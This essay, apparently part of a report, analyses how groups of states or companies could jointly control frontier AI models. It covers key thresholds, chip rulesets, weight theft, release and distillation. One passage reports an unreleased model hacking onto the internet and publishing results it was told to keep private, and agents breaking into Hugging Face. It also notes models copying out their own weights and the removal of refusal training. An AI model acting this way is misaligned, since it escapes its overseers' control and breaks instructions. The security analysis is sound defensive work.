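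Outsiders have never seen a full record of what happened. The tests were small, and someone at Microsoft may not have thought of them as a release. If so, the agreement needed a clearer definition of a release. The board also had no technical means of enforcing its decisions. Microsoft had the model and the computers to run it, so the tests could go ahead whether or not the board knew about them.

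### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A single government exercised a much more effective veto. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

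The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the concern to a report on work by Amazon researchers. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that almost no company could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

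Anthropic complied anyway. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right about the danger, because Anthropic had a commercial interest and the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the case.

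In late June the government let a small group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored access the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for security problems. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although Anthropic had not needed such approval when it released the model before the order.

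This veto worked because an American company couldn't ignore an American order, even though the Commerce Department didn't hold a key to the weights. The order stopped the public from using the models, which was apparently what the government wanted, but by its terms it left Anthropic's American staff free to keep working on them.

No other government had to consent to Fable 5's suspension or its return. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before the release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Seven months earlier, Abecassis and colleagues had warned that countries relying on American or Chinese AI could be cut off completely. They were thinking mainly of deliberate pressure. In June, America's allies lost access over a security concern about one model, probably as a side effect.

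### What the September 2026 promises add

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 might have made the dispute over Fable 5 easier to settle, because independent experts inside the company could have assessed the reported weakness themselves. They couldn't stop a release, but they could warn a government with the power to do so, if their contracts allowed it.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor may find problems that a company's own staff missed or kept quiet about. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would break no law. The accord also gives other governments no vote on what the companies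 train or release.

The United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Nothing they have announced lets either government inspect the other's training runs or stop a release. The countries that would partner with America under Forethought's plan are not part of the talks.

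## Choosing the threshold and changing the keyholders

A consortium that gives keys to its members has to decide how many of them must agree, who may change that number, and how to replace a member. Forethought's plan requires six of nine founders to unlock the weights, while some schemes for AI chips require every keyholder to sign. The best number depends on which failure the members fear more.

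### Five keyholders and two kinds of failure

Suppose five keyholders guard a model. Each has a 10% chance of capture, meaning that their key is controlled through bribery, hacking or force by somebody who wants to misuse it. Each also has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the others need a signature. All these chances are independent.

A wrongful authorization is possible if an attacker has captured at least k holders. A deadlock occurs if fewer than k holders are available. With a threshold of three, the chance of a wrongful authorization is the chance of exactly three, four or five captures:

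10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or 0.86%.

There are 10 ways to choose three of the five holders, and 5 ways to choose four. The other figures come from the same method.

| Signatures needed (k) | Wrongful authorization | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three signatures are the best choice if a wrongful authorization and a deadlock are equally bad. Moving from three to four lowers the risk of wrongful authorization by 0.81 percentage points but raises the risk of deadlock by 7.29 points, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful authorization is more than nine times as bad as a deadlock. For a move from four to five, it must be more than 729 times as bad. Wrongly releasing the weights of a dangerous model could easily be more than nine times as bad as a deadlock, since nobody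 can undo the release. Wrongly authorizing an urgent security repair might not be, so the same five holders could sensibly use different thresholds for different acts.

Adding independent holders can reduce both risks. Under the same assumptions, Forethought's six-of-nine rule has a 0.006% chance of wrongful authorization and a 0.83% chance of deadlock. Deadlock is about as likely as under a three-of-five rule, but wrongful authorization is more than 100 times less likely.

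These figures are optimistic, partly because a captured holder may also refuse to sign legitimate requests. If each holder has an independent 20% chance of being captured or unavailable, the chance of deadlock under a three-of-five rule is 5.8%. Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem, as they were at Minot and Bybit. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw gives an attacker all five keys, no threshold can bring the risk of wrongful authorization below 1%.

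### When any one party can act

With k = 1, mistakes happen often even if no keyholder is captured. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several parties who all want what is best for everyone but can misjudge it. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner did, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

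In the model, an act has a true value V, and each party's estimate of it is V plus a random error. A party goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the probability that at least one of N parties does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the act is harmful, with V = −1. Each party then has a 16% chance of thinking it worthwhile. With five parties, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 58%, although none of them is biased or selfish. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would be 3.1%.

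Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If the act is good (V = 1), each party has a 16% chance of thinking it harmful, and the chance that at least one will block it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as an example. A majority vote does well in both cases because it follows the middle estimate, so one party's large mistake doesn't decide the outcome.

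Parties who can't hold a vote can still protect themselves if each asks what it would mean to be the only one in favour. Under the model's assumptions, each party should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two parties, or 1 when there are four.

One objection is that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a bias toward independent action may have benefited societies that strongly discouraged it. The objection is stronger for a scientist with an unpopular theory than for a company about to release model weights it can never recall.

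Choosing the voters also raises a problem. A vote limited to parties that can perform an act may be biased towards it, because those who thought it harmful may never have developed the means to do it. A group of keyholders limited to companies or states with frontier models would have this bias.

### What happens if nobody signs

The effect of a veto depends on what the chips do without a signature. Suppose all five keyholders must agree, and one of them thinks a new kind of training run is dangerous. If the chips block every run until the keyholders approve it, that keyholder can stop the run alone. If the chips allow every run until the keyholders sign a rule against it, even four worried keyholders can't stop the run if the fifth refuses to sign.

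A veto favours the most cautious keyholder when runs are forbidden by default, and the most risk-tolerant one when they are allowed. Aarne and Petrie make the second point about their own scheme for updating the rules on AI chips. They add that a larger group is likely to include someone even more tolerant of risk, and would take longer to agree.

Sastry and colleagues warn that a veto gives its holder "enormous power." The warning applies with either default, because a holder can demand money or chips for a signature it would have given for free.

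### Rules that expire after three months

In the basic version of Aarne and Petrie's scheme, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would set the rules for the sealed FlexHEG chips. Smaller states could form a bloc and share one approver's key. All the approvers must sign any new rules, which makes it hard for some of them to use the rules against a rival, for instance by slowing down the type of chip that rival mainly uses.

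Each set of rules has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, which a clock on the chip tracks. If the owner hasn't installed new rules by then, the chip locks. Early versions might last only a month so that engineers could repair mistakes quickly. Without expiry dates, a state could delay an update until everyone else had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rules.

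Expiry also lets any approver refuse to sign the next rules until the deadline is near, then demand concessions from the others to keep every chip from locking. This would be especially dangerous if the approver had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules without changing them.

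But extensions allow a new kind of cheating. Suppose all five approvers agree on stricter rules, and one signature is enough for an extension. One of them could sign the new rules in public, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using those in a hidden data centre. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes it harder for approvers to keep the old rules secretly, but it brings back the hostage problem. If an extension takes m of the five signatures, any m approvers can secretly keep the old rules, and any 6 − m can lock the chips by refusing to sign. With m = 1, one approver can keep the old rules, but all five would have to refuse before the chips locked. Setting m = 5 reverses these numbers. Under a majority rule, either kind of abuse takes three approvers.

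Aarne and Petrie suggest two further protections. The chips could prove to other parties which rules they are running and block any return to older ones, but a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. The approvers' signing keys could also be kept in secure devices that number each signature and will not sign two sets of rules for the same period, though the details still need research.

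Even with extensions, a state that finds a flaw freeing its own chips from the rules can refuse to sign the repair. The majority can keep the flawed rules in force but can't fix them, so the rules still bind the other states' chips but not that state's. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might stop important states from joining.

Letting a supermajority change the rules would solve this, since four of five approvers could install the repair without the fifth. But they could also install a rule that crippled the fifth's chips. For that reason, major states would probably insist on a veto, although a state might accept a supermajority rule if it thought it was as likely to be in the majority as outside it.

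A baseline ruleset, the minimum permissions that chips would fall back on, would make losing a vote less damaging. If it allowed most ordinary uses of AI, a state that disliked the new rules could let the old ones expire and carry on with those uses. The scheme might then not need extensions. But the baseline would be hard to build into early chips, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

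The founders could also agree on rules about future rules, such as a ban on discriminating against any state. Such a ban would be very hard to express precisely enough for a chip to check. A ratchet is simpler because it only allows the rules to become more permissive. Removing the expiry dates would have much the same effect, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. But then nobody could add a restriction after discovering a new danger, or force owners to fix a security flaw.

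A ratchet would work better if the first rules were very strict. After a major accident, for example, states might ban all computation above a moderate limit and then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Even these rules could become too weak if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

### Renewing the shares without changing the secret

The keyholders will change, and shares may leak one at a time over many years. In proactive secret sharing, the holders replace all their shares at regular intervals without changing the secret.

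In the earlier example of secret sharing, the secret was 7, and the line 7 + 3x (mod 11) gave three holders the shares 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them could recover the secret. To renew the shares, each holder chooses a random line with the value 0 at x = 0 and tells each of the others its value at their point. Suppose the lines are x, 5x and 9x. They add up to 15x, which is 4x modulo 11, and each holder adds the value of 4x at their point to their old share:

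- The first holder has 10 + 4 = 14, which leaves 3.
- The second has 2 + 8 = 10.
- The third has 5 + 12 = 17, which leaves 6.

The new shares are on the line 7 + 7x, so the secret is still 7. The first two holders can check this as before: 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. A thief who had stolen the first holder's old share, 10, and the second holder's new share, also 10, would get 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 instead of 7. With monthly renewal, the thief would have to steal both shares in the same month.

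Holders can also move the secret to a new group without assembling it. In this example, two old holders would each use a fresh random line to split their share among the newcomers, and each newcomer would combine the two pieces into a new share. The new group can be larger and have a different threshold. Real schemes need extra checks to catch a holder who sends false values.

The weakness is that old shares can still be combined. If the first two holders kept theirs, they could recover the secret, 7, years after leaving, even if they left at different times. Nobody can prove that they have deleted their share.

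To shut out former keyholders, the group has to change the secret itself. For a decryption key, the group must re-encrypt the weights with a new key, which helps only if the former holders can't get a copy of the old encrypted file. For a signing key, every machine has to accept a new public key and reject the old one.

### How the internet changes its root key

In October 2026 the internet went through this kind of change. The Domain Name System (DNS) converts names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An addition called DNSSEC signs the answers so that computers can detect forgeries. The signatures form a chain that ends at a single root key. The servers that look up addresses, called resolvers, must have the public half of that key in advance.

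ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates domain names, keeps the private half of the root key in secure devices. It normally can't use the key without several outside volunteers, according to ICANNWiki's *Trusted Community Representative*. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root key, describes two groups of these volunteers in its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. Cryptographic officers attend signing ceremonies once or twice a year and bring a key that opens a safe deposit box, which holds a smart card that helps activate the device. Recovery key share holders keep smart cards that can decrypt a backup after a catastrophe.

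An officer who left with a copy of the deposit-box key would still have to get into ICANN's building to use it. A recovery card is more like a cryptographic share because a former holder could keep it, but the card is useless without the encrypted backup.

Custodians change slowly. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* shows that some who started in 2010 served until 2023, 2024 or 2025. ICANN appointed eight new ones in November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025). ICANN therefore helps choose the people who watch it. The operator's own Policy Management Authority also issues the rules, including IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). The custodians can refuse to take part in a ceremony they distrust, but the system depends on ICANN much more than a treaty among rival states could depend on any single organization.

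The root key has changed only twice. ICANN planned the first change for 11 October 2017 but postponed it because of confusing signals about which resolvers were ready. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) explains that some resolvers reported keys the root had never used, while others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) describes how its board approved a new date and the change went ahead exactly a year late. The change caused little disruption. ICANN's community had agreed beforehand how much harm would justify going back to the old key, according to ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018).

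For the second change, ICANN added the new key to the DNS in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Resolvers accept a new key automatically only if the old one has signed it and they have seen it for at least 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that an impostor would therefore have to keep control for more than a month before resolvers trusted a false key. In July 2026, ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key, and warned that validating resolvers without it would stop working.

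ICANN switched to the new key as planned on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. At the time of the notice, ICANN was still assessing reports that the switch had affected some systems. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

AI chips would need a similar overlap between old and new keys, along with a waiting period in which others could object. The chip's rules would also need an expiry date to force the owner to switch, because an owner who dislikes the new keyholders may prefer to keep the old ones. DNSSEC can mostly do without an expiry date because a resolver's service fails without the new key, so its operator wants to switch.

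### Who may amend the amendment rule

Aarne and Petrie would put the approvers' public keys into each chip during assembly. If an update can replace those keys, the people who sign updates can choose their own successors. Otherwise, a state that collapses or turns hostile keeps its veto for the life of the chip.

If the whole group shared a single threshold key, holders could transfer their shares to new members without changing anything on the chips. But the signature would be the same however many people had produced it, so a captured quorum could quietly give all the shares to its allies. Separate keys for each approver are harder to replace, but every replacement is visible.

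A threshold gives little protection if fewer holders can change it than are needed to meet it. If deploying a model takes four signatures out of five but amending the rules takes only three, three holders can lower the deployment threshold to three and then deploy. The power to expel members by majority vote creates the same weakness, since three allied holders can remove the other two and then satisfy even a rule that requires unanimity.

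Changing the amendment rule should take at least as many signatures as the strictest rule it can affect. In Forethought's draft treaty, a gap that could let the United States make major decisions alone would also let it rewrite the voting rules. The founders could build the amendment rule permanently into the chips, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it. As a compromise, they could require unanimity to change the rule and a delay of several months before any change takes effect. One keyholder could still block a necessary reform, but no group could change the rule without the others knowing in advance.

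### When a keyholder dies, merges, changes government or leaves

If a keyholder dies and nobody replaces them, a three-of-five rule becomes three of four. With the same 10% risks as before, the chance of wrongful authorization falls from 0.86% to 0.37%, but the chance of deadlock rises to 5.2%. The group could name a substitute for each holder in advance. IANA's list of past custodians includes several people who served as backups. The four survivors could also issue a new share to a successor, but they should do so soon, because two more deaths would leave too few holders to recover the secret.

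A merger between keyholders leaves the number of keys unchanged but reduces the number of independent owners. If two of the five holders merge and their keys fail together, the chances of wrongful authorization and deadlock each rise from 0.86% to 2.8%. The agreement could require the merged company to give up one key, and apply the same rule when one holder buys a large stake in another. Otherwise one owner might control enough keys to act alone, as one company did at Ronin.

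A government's key should belong to an office, so that it passes to the winner of an election. The new government might still disagree with approvals its predecessor signed, which is another reason to give approvals an expiry date. After a coup or a disputed election, two groups may claim the same key, and the wrong one may have the device that holds it. The other holders could treat the key as unavailable until they agreed whom to recognize. Under a three-of-five rule they could still approve requests without it, but under a unanimity rule all approvals would stop. Some holders might also call an election disputed because they disliked the result.

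Expulsion is harder because the departing member has reason to resist. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a party that votes but intends to do as it likes regardless of the result. The threat of exclusion may also persuade others to respect the vote. With a threshold of three, the expelled member can use its old share only with two other old shares, so the remaining members should renew their shares and delete the old ones at once.

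An expelled member would still have its data centres. If expulsion locked all its chips, it would have a strong reason to look for a way around the locks as soon as it expected to lose the vote. Letting the chips fall back on a baseline ruleset would give it less reason to do so, but would also make expulsion a weaker threat.

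## Copying the weights and releasing them alone

A keyholder that expects to lose its vote may find it easier to run a copy of the weights elsewhere than to attack the locks on its chips. With a complete, readable copy, it can run the model on any machine that doesn't require signatures, whatever the other members do with their keys. It can also change the model. MIRI (2024), an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told the US government that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and standard tests often miss the damage.

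The other members can't recall the copy. A holder who deletes one copy may have made another, and once somebody publishes the weights, anyone can download them. The group would still control its own copy and its future models, but it would no longer have joint control of this model.

### Four routes out of the data centre

| Who takes the copy | What they start with | Does a limit on outgoing data help? |
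|---|---|---|
| An outside thief | Nothing, until they break in | Yes, a great deal |
| An insider | Permission to use the systems, perhaps to enter the building | Over the network, but not against a disk in a pocket |
| The state where the machines stand | The building, and power over its staff | No |
| A keyholder that releases the weights | A complete copy, or the means to make one | Only if somebody else enforces it |

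Two-person rules are the main defence against insiders, but a malicious employee could also get a well-behaved AI to hand its own weights to a foreign government, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out. MIRI also worries that a model could copy itself out on its own initiative. No developer has reported this, but Transformer reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and published benchmark results it had been told to keep private. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped those results from getting out, because they were tiny compared with a set of weights.

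A host state can send in police or soldiers, or order the operator to cooperate. If it seizes a data centre that is switched off, and enough key shares are abroad, it gets only encrypted weights. If it seizes the machines while the model is running, only the hardware protects the decrypted weights, and the state's engineers can take as long as they need to break that protection.

A member with one share of a decryption key cannot release the model's weights alone, but the developer that trained the model or the country that runs it may have a complete copy. Who can release a model alone therefore depends on who has technical control, which may not be clear from the voting rules.

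### How long a terabyte takes to send

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second, sending it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days.

A longer transfer gives the defenders more time to notice it. If they have a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, the chance that a transfer lasting *T* days escapes detection is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The table assumes *p* = 1%. It also shows how many conversations the same connection could carry if each token takes four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens per second.

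| Outbound limit | Time to send the weights | Chance of escaping detection | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 99% | 62,500 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 39% | 625 |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 0.009% | 62 |

The formula comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights can be compressed much further than engineers had assumed, which could cut the time for a theft from months to days. They tested whether compressed models remain useful only on fairly small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, but they have some evidence that larger models compress more easily. If a thief could make the file ten times smaller, the 93 days would fall to nine and the chance of escaping detection would rise from 39% to 91%. To restore the original protection,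 the defenders would have to cut the limit to a tenth and serve a tenth as many users.

### What the SL5 rules confine, and the cost

The draft standard for the highest security level, SL5, relies heavily on this difference in size. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in isolated networks called weight enclaves, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. Each enclave must be inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

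These rules depend on the weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave, which may not be true of a popular chatbot. At four bytes per token, a service that produces 250 billion tokens a day sends out a terabyte, as much data as the weights. The draft avoids this problem by allowing no connection between the protected network and the outside world. It is meant mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, so a model that serves the public would need a different arrangement.

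Even internal use requires some limits on how much output leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer is sent out. The protected model could also write only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside the enclave would carry out.

Training across several sites would suffer most, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and a full set of updates can be about as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, one exchange would take three months. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with, for example, a daily delivery of disks, but they accept that training across distant sites may prove infeasible. They leave open whether any long-distance connection can be made secure enough against a state.

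States sharing a model would face a further problem. MIRI argues that weights are safer in fewer places, which is surely right for preventing theft. But if all the readable weights are in one facility, the host country could seize them all. A second enclave abroad would let the project continue after such a seizure, but it would also give a second host a complete copy to seize. The members would have to decide whether theft or seizure by another member worried them more.

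Among the leading developers, Anthropic seems to have been the most explicit about limiting the rate of outgoing data. In May 2025 it said it expected its limits to eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its systems. The limits evidently weren't that low yet, and Anthropic designed its protections at the time to stop attackers other than states. Introducing the limits had forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the SL5 draft, but that doesn't commit either company to follow it.

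### Leaks so far

In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. In early 2024 Mistral, a French developer, reported a leak after an anonymous user posted a link to its weights on the message board 4chan. MIRI cites both leaks as evidence that weights become public without the developer's consent, although it thought models at the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe.

No developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the second breach began at an outside cloud provider hosting the company's research machines. The hackers reached unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers,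 according to a Chinese news report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, also mentions partly built models.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the unfinished weights came from a frontier model. But the case shows how a model's security can come to depend on several organizations. Keeping a customer's weights safe required both Fireworks and its cloud provider to be secure. A group of keyholders would have the same problem if it let contractors host its model.

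The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. A criminal who wants a ransom has to reveal the theft, but a government that steals a model to use it has good reason to keep quiet. The victim may not know about the theft, or may not want to tell its investors.

### Publishing as a threat

Suppose a project has five member states, and four are about to vote to shut the fifth out of a powerful model. If the fifth has a complete copy of the weights, it can publish them or pass them to an ally. It can also threaten to do either unless the others give way.

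Publishing the weights hurts the state that does it, because its rivals get the model too. The threat is therefore most believable from a member that expects to lose access anyway, or that would rather everybody had the model than leave it to the other four. It is less believable from the leading member, which would lose the most by giving up an exclusive advantage. A private transfer to an ally is more attractive because it keeps the model from most rivals, and the other members may never find out.

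A member that is behind may even gain from publishing the weights if a strong public model wins it users and allies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is narrowing its gap with the United States. Chinese developers are publishing their own models, so they aren't breaking an agreement, but a member that felt it was losing would have a similar incentive.

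The fifth state still has its copy after the others concede, so it can repeat the threat and make the same demand before the next vote. A veto over a training run expires when the run ends, but this threat lasts until the model becomes obsolete or the others stop caring who has it.

If all five states had complete copies, any one of them could release the model, whatever threshold the treaty set. Because of the unilateralist's curse, one could do so even if none wanted to threaten anybody.

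### Does open release prevent domination?

Many people favor publishing weights. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a public letter in the summer of 2026 argued for the importance of open models. Keyholders could deny a powerful model to everybody else, but nobody can withdraw a published model from people who have downloaded it. When the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, users in allied countries lost access overnight, which couldn't have happened with a model on their own machines.

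Open models also let organizations work independently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own computers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this kept the attackers' data, and the login credentials it mentioned, on the company's systems. MIRI, which is generally wary of open release, accepts that outside researchers learn more about a model's safety when they have its weights.

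The argument against release is that it gives the model to everyone at once, including whoever the keyholders were most worried about, and cannot be reversed. A published model that helps people make biological weapons will still do so after everyone agrees that publishing it was a mistake. Legal conditions on the release have little force. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited it.

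Open release also gives only limited protection against domination, because it distributes the weights but not the chips needed to run them. A country with most of the world's AI computing power could run far more copies of a published model than anyone else, and use them to build a better model that it kept to itself. The keyholders would lose exclusive use of the published model, but they might still be the only ones able to use it on a large scale.

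At present, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because there is no shared standard. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding case by case, with developers publishing a model only when they have good evidence that people can manage the risks. This approach seems reasonable for joint projects too. The members could agree in advance to publish older models once those models pass certain tests, which would give outsiders some benefit and make it harder for one member to justify publishing alone. They should also agree on whether giving the weights to an ally or a contractor counts as a release.

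### What might deter a keyholder

A member that is thinking of releasing the weights will compare what it gains with what it risks. If releasing is worth *g* more to it than accepting the vote, and the others have a probability *q* of proving who did it and imposing a penalty *P*, the threat of punishment deters it only if

*qP* > *g*.

If the gain *g* is 30 and the penalty is 100, the others need more than a 30% chance of catching and punishing the culprit to deter it. If a state believes that losing the vote would leave it dominated by another state, *g* may be larger than any penalty the others could impose.

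Giving each holder weights with a slightly different hidden mark would increase *q*, because a leaked copy could be traced to its holder. Brown and colleagues compared marking with making weights harder to compress or harder to find, and judged it the most promising because it takes few resources and the marks are reasonably hard to remove. But a mark doesn't show who leaked the copy. A state whose copy turned up online could say that somebody had stolen it, and the others might not be able to prove otherwise. Investigators also need to obtain the copy to check its mark, so marks do little to deter a secret transfer. Whoever adds the marks has also probably had the unmarked original.

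Penalties work best on people and companies within reach of a court. An employee can go to prison, and a company can lose its licence or its shares in the project. States are harder to punish, although the other members could cut off a state's chip supplies or keep the deposit it paid on joining. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security. Governments still need to develop that strategy, and it is aimed at foreign thieves. Deterring a partner with a legitimate copy might be harder, because the other members would often still need that partner.

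MIRI mentions research on models that run only on particular chips, which would make leaked weights worthless elsewhere. This would protect a group only if nobody had ever had a version that ran on ordinary chips, and the developer usually has had one. MIRI also mentions training models to resist fine-tuning for specified harmful tasks. This might prevent someone from making a fairly harmless model dangerous, but it wouldn't help if the model was already dangerous when it leaked.

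Otherwise the group would have to deny the culprit enough chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors track chips from the factory, because secret data centres may be hard to find. They focused mainly on large training runs, and worried that someone might combine clusters of about 5,000 chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, with a few more needed for working space. One of their most promising ideas is to limit each group of 128 chips to an external connection too slow for training jointly with other groups but fast enough to send out text. A stolen model could run on one such group without exceeding the limit.

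Chip tracking could still keep a culprit from running millions of copies of the model. That would seriously hinder a state that wanted to automate its research or army, but it would barely hinder a group that needed only one copy to help design a weapon.

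## Rebuilding the system by distillation or retraining

A developer or state that can't get the weights of a jointly controlled model can try to build another model that does the same work. It could train its own model on the locked model's answers (distillation), try to calculate the weights from the model's responses to queries, or train a comparable model from scratch. None of these methods requires a key, because none involves opening the locked weights file.

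| Route | What it needs | What it yields | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Many answers, a model to train, and chips | Similar ability in at least the areas the answers cover | Perhaps millions of dollars for the answers, plus the training |
| Extracting weights through queries | Detailed numerical output from the model | So far, one layer of a commercial model | Between $20 and $2,000 in 2024 |
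| Training afresh | Chips, data, staff and good methods | A comparable model with different weights | Falling severalfold a year for the main run |

### Distilling Claude

In distillation, a "teacher" model answers a large set of questions, and developers train a "student" model to respond similarly. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The student's weights differ from the teacher's, but whoever trains the student has a complete, readable copy of the student's weights and can run it without anyone's consent.

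Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic says it identified the companies mainly from internet addresses and data attached to the requests. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek and others in a memo to a congressional committee earlier in February.

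Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven laboratories in China. The table uses its figures as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
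| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These counts are provisional. *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier told US senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The September figure covers an overlapping period and is more than five times higher. Alibaba's traffic may have risen sharply, or Anthropic may have found accounts it had missed.

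On 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and that four of the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Chen and Li's state newspaper article, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), reported that China's commerce ministry also rejected the claims, called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

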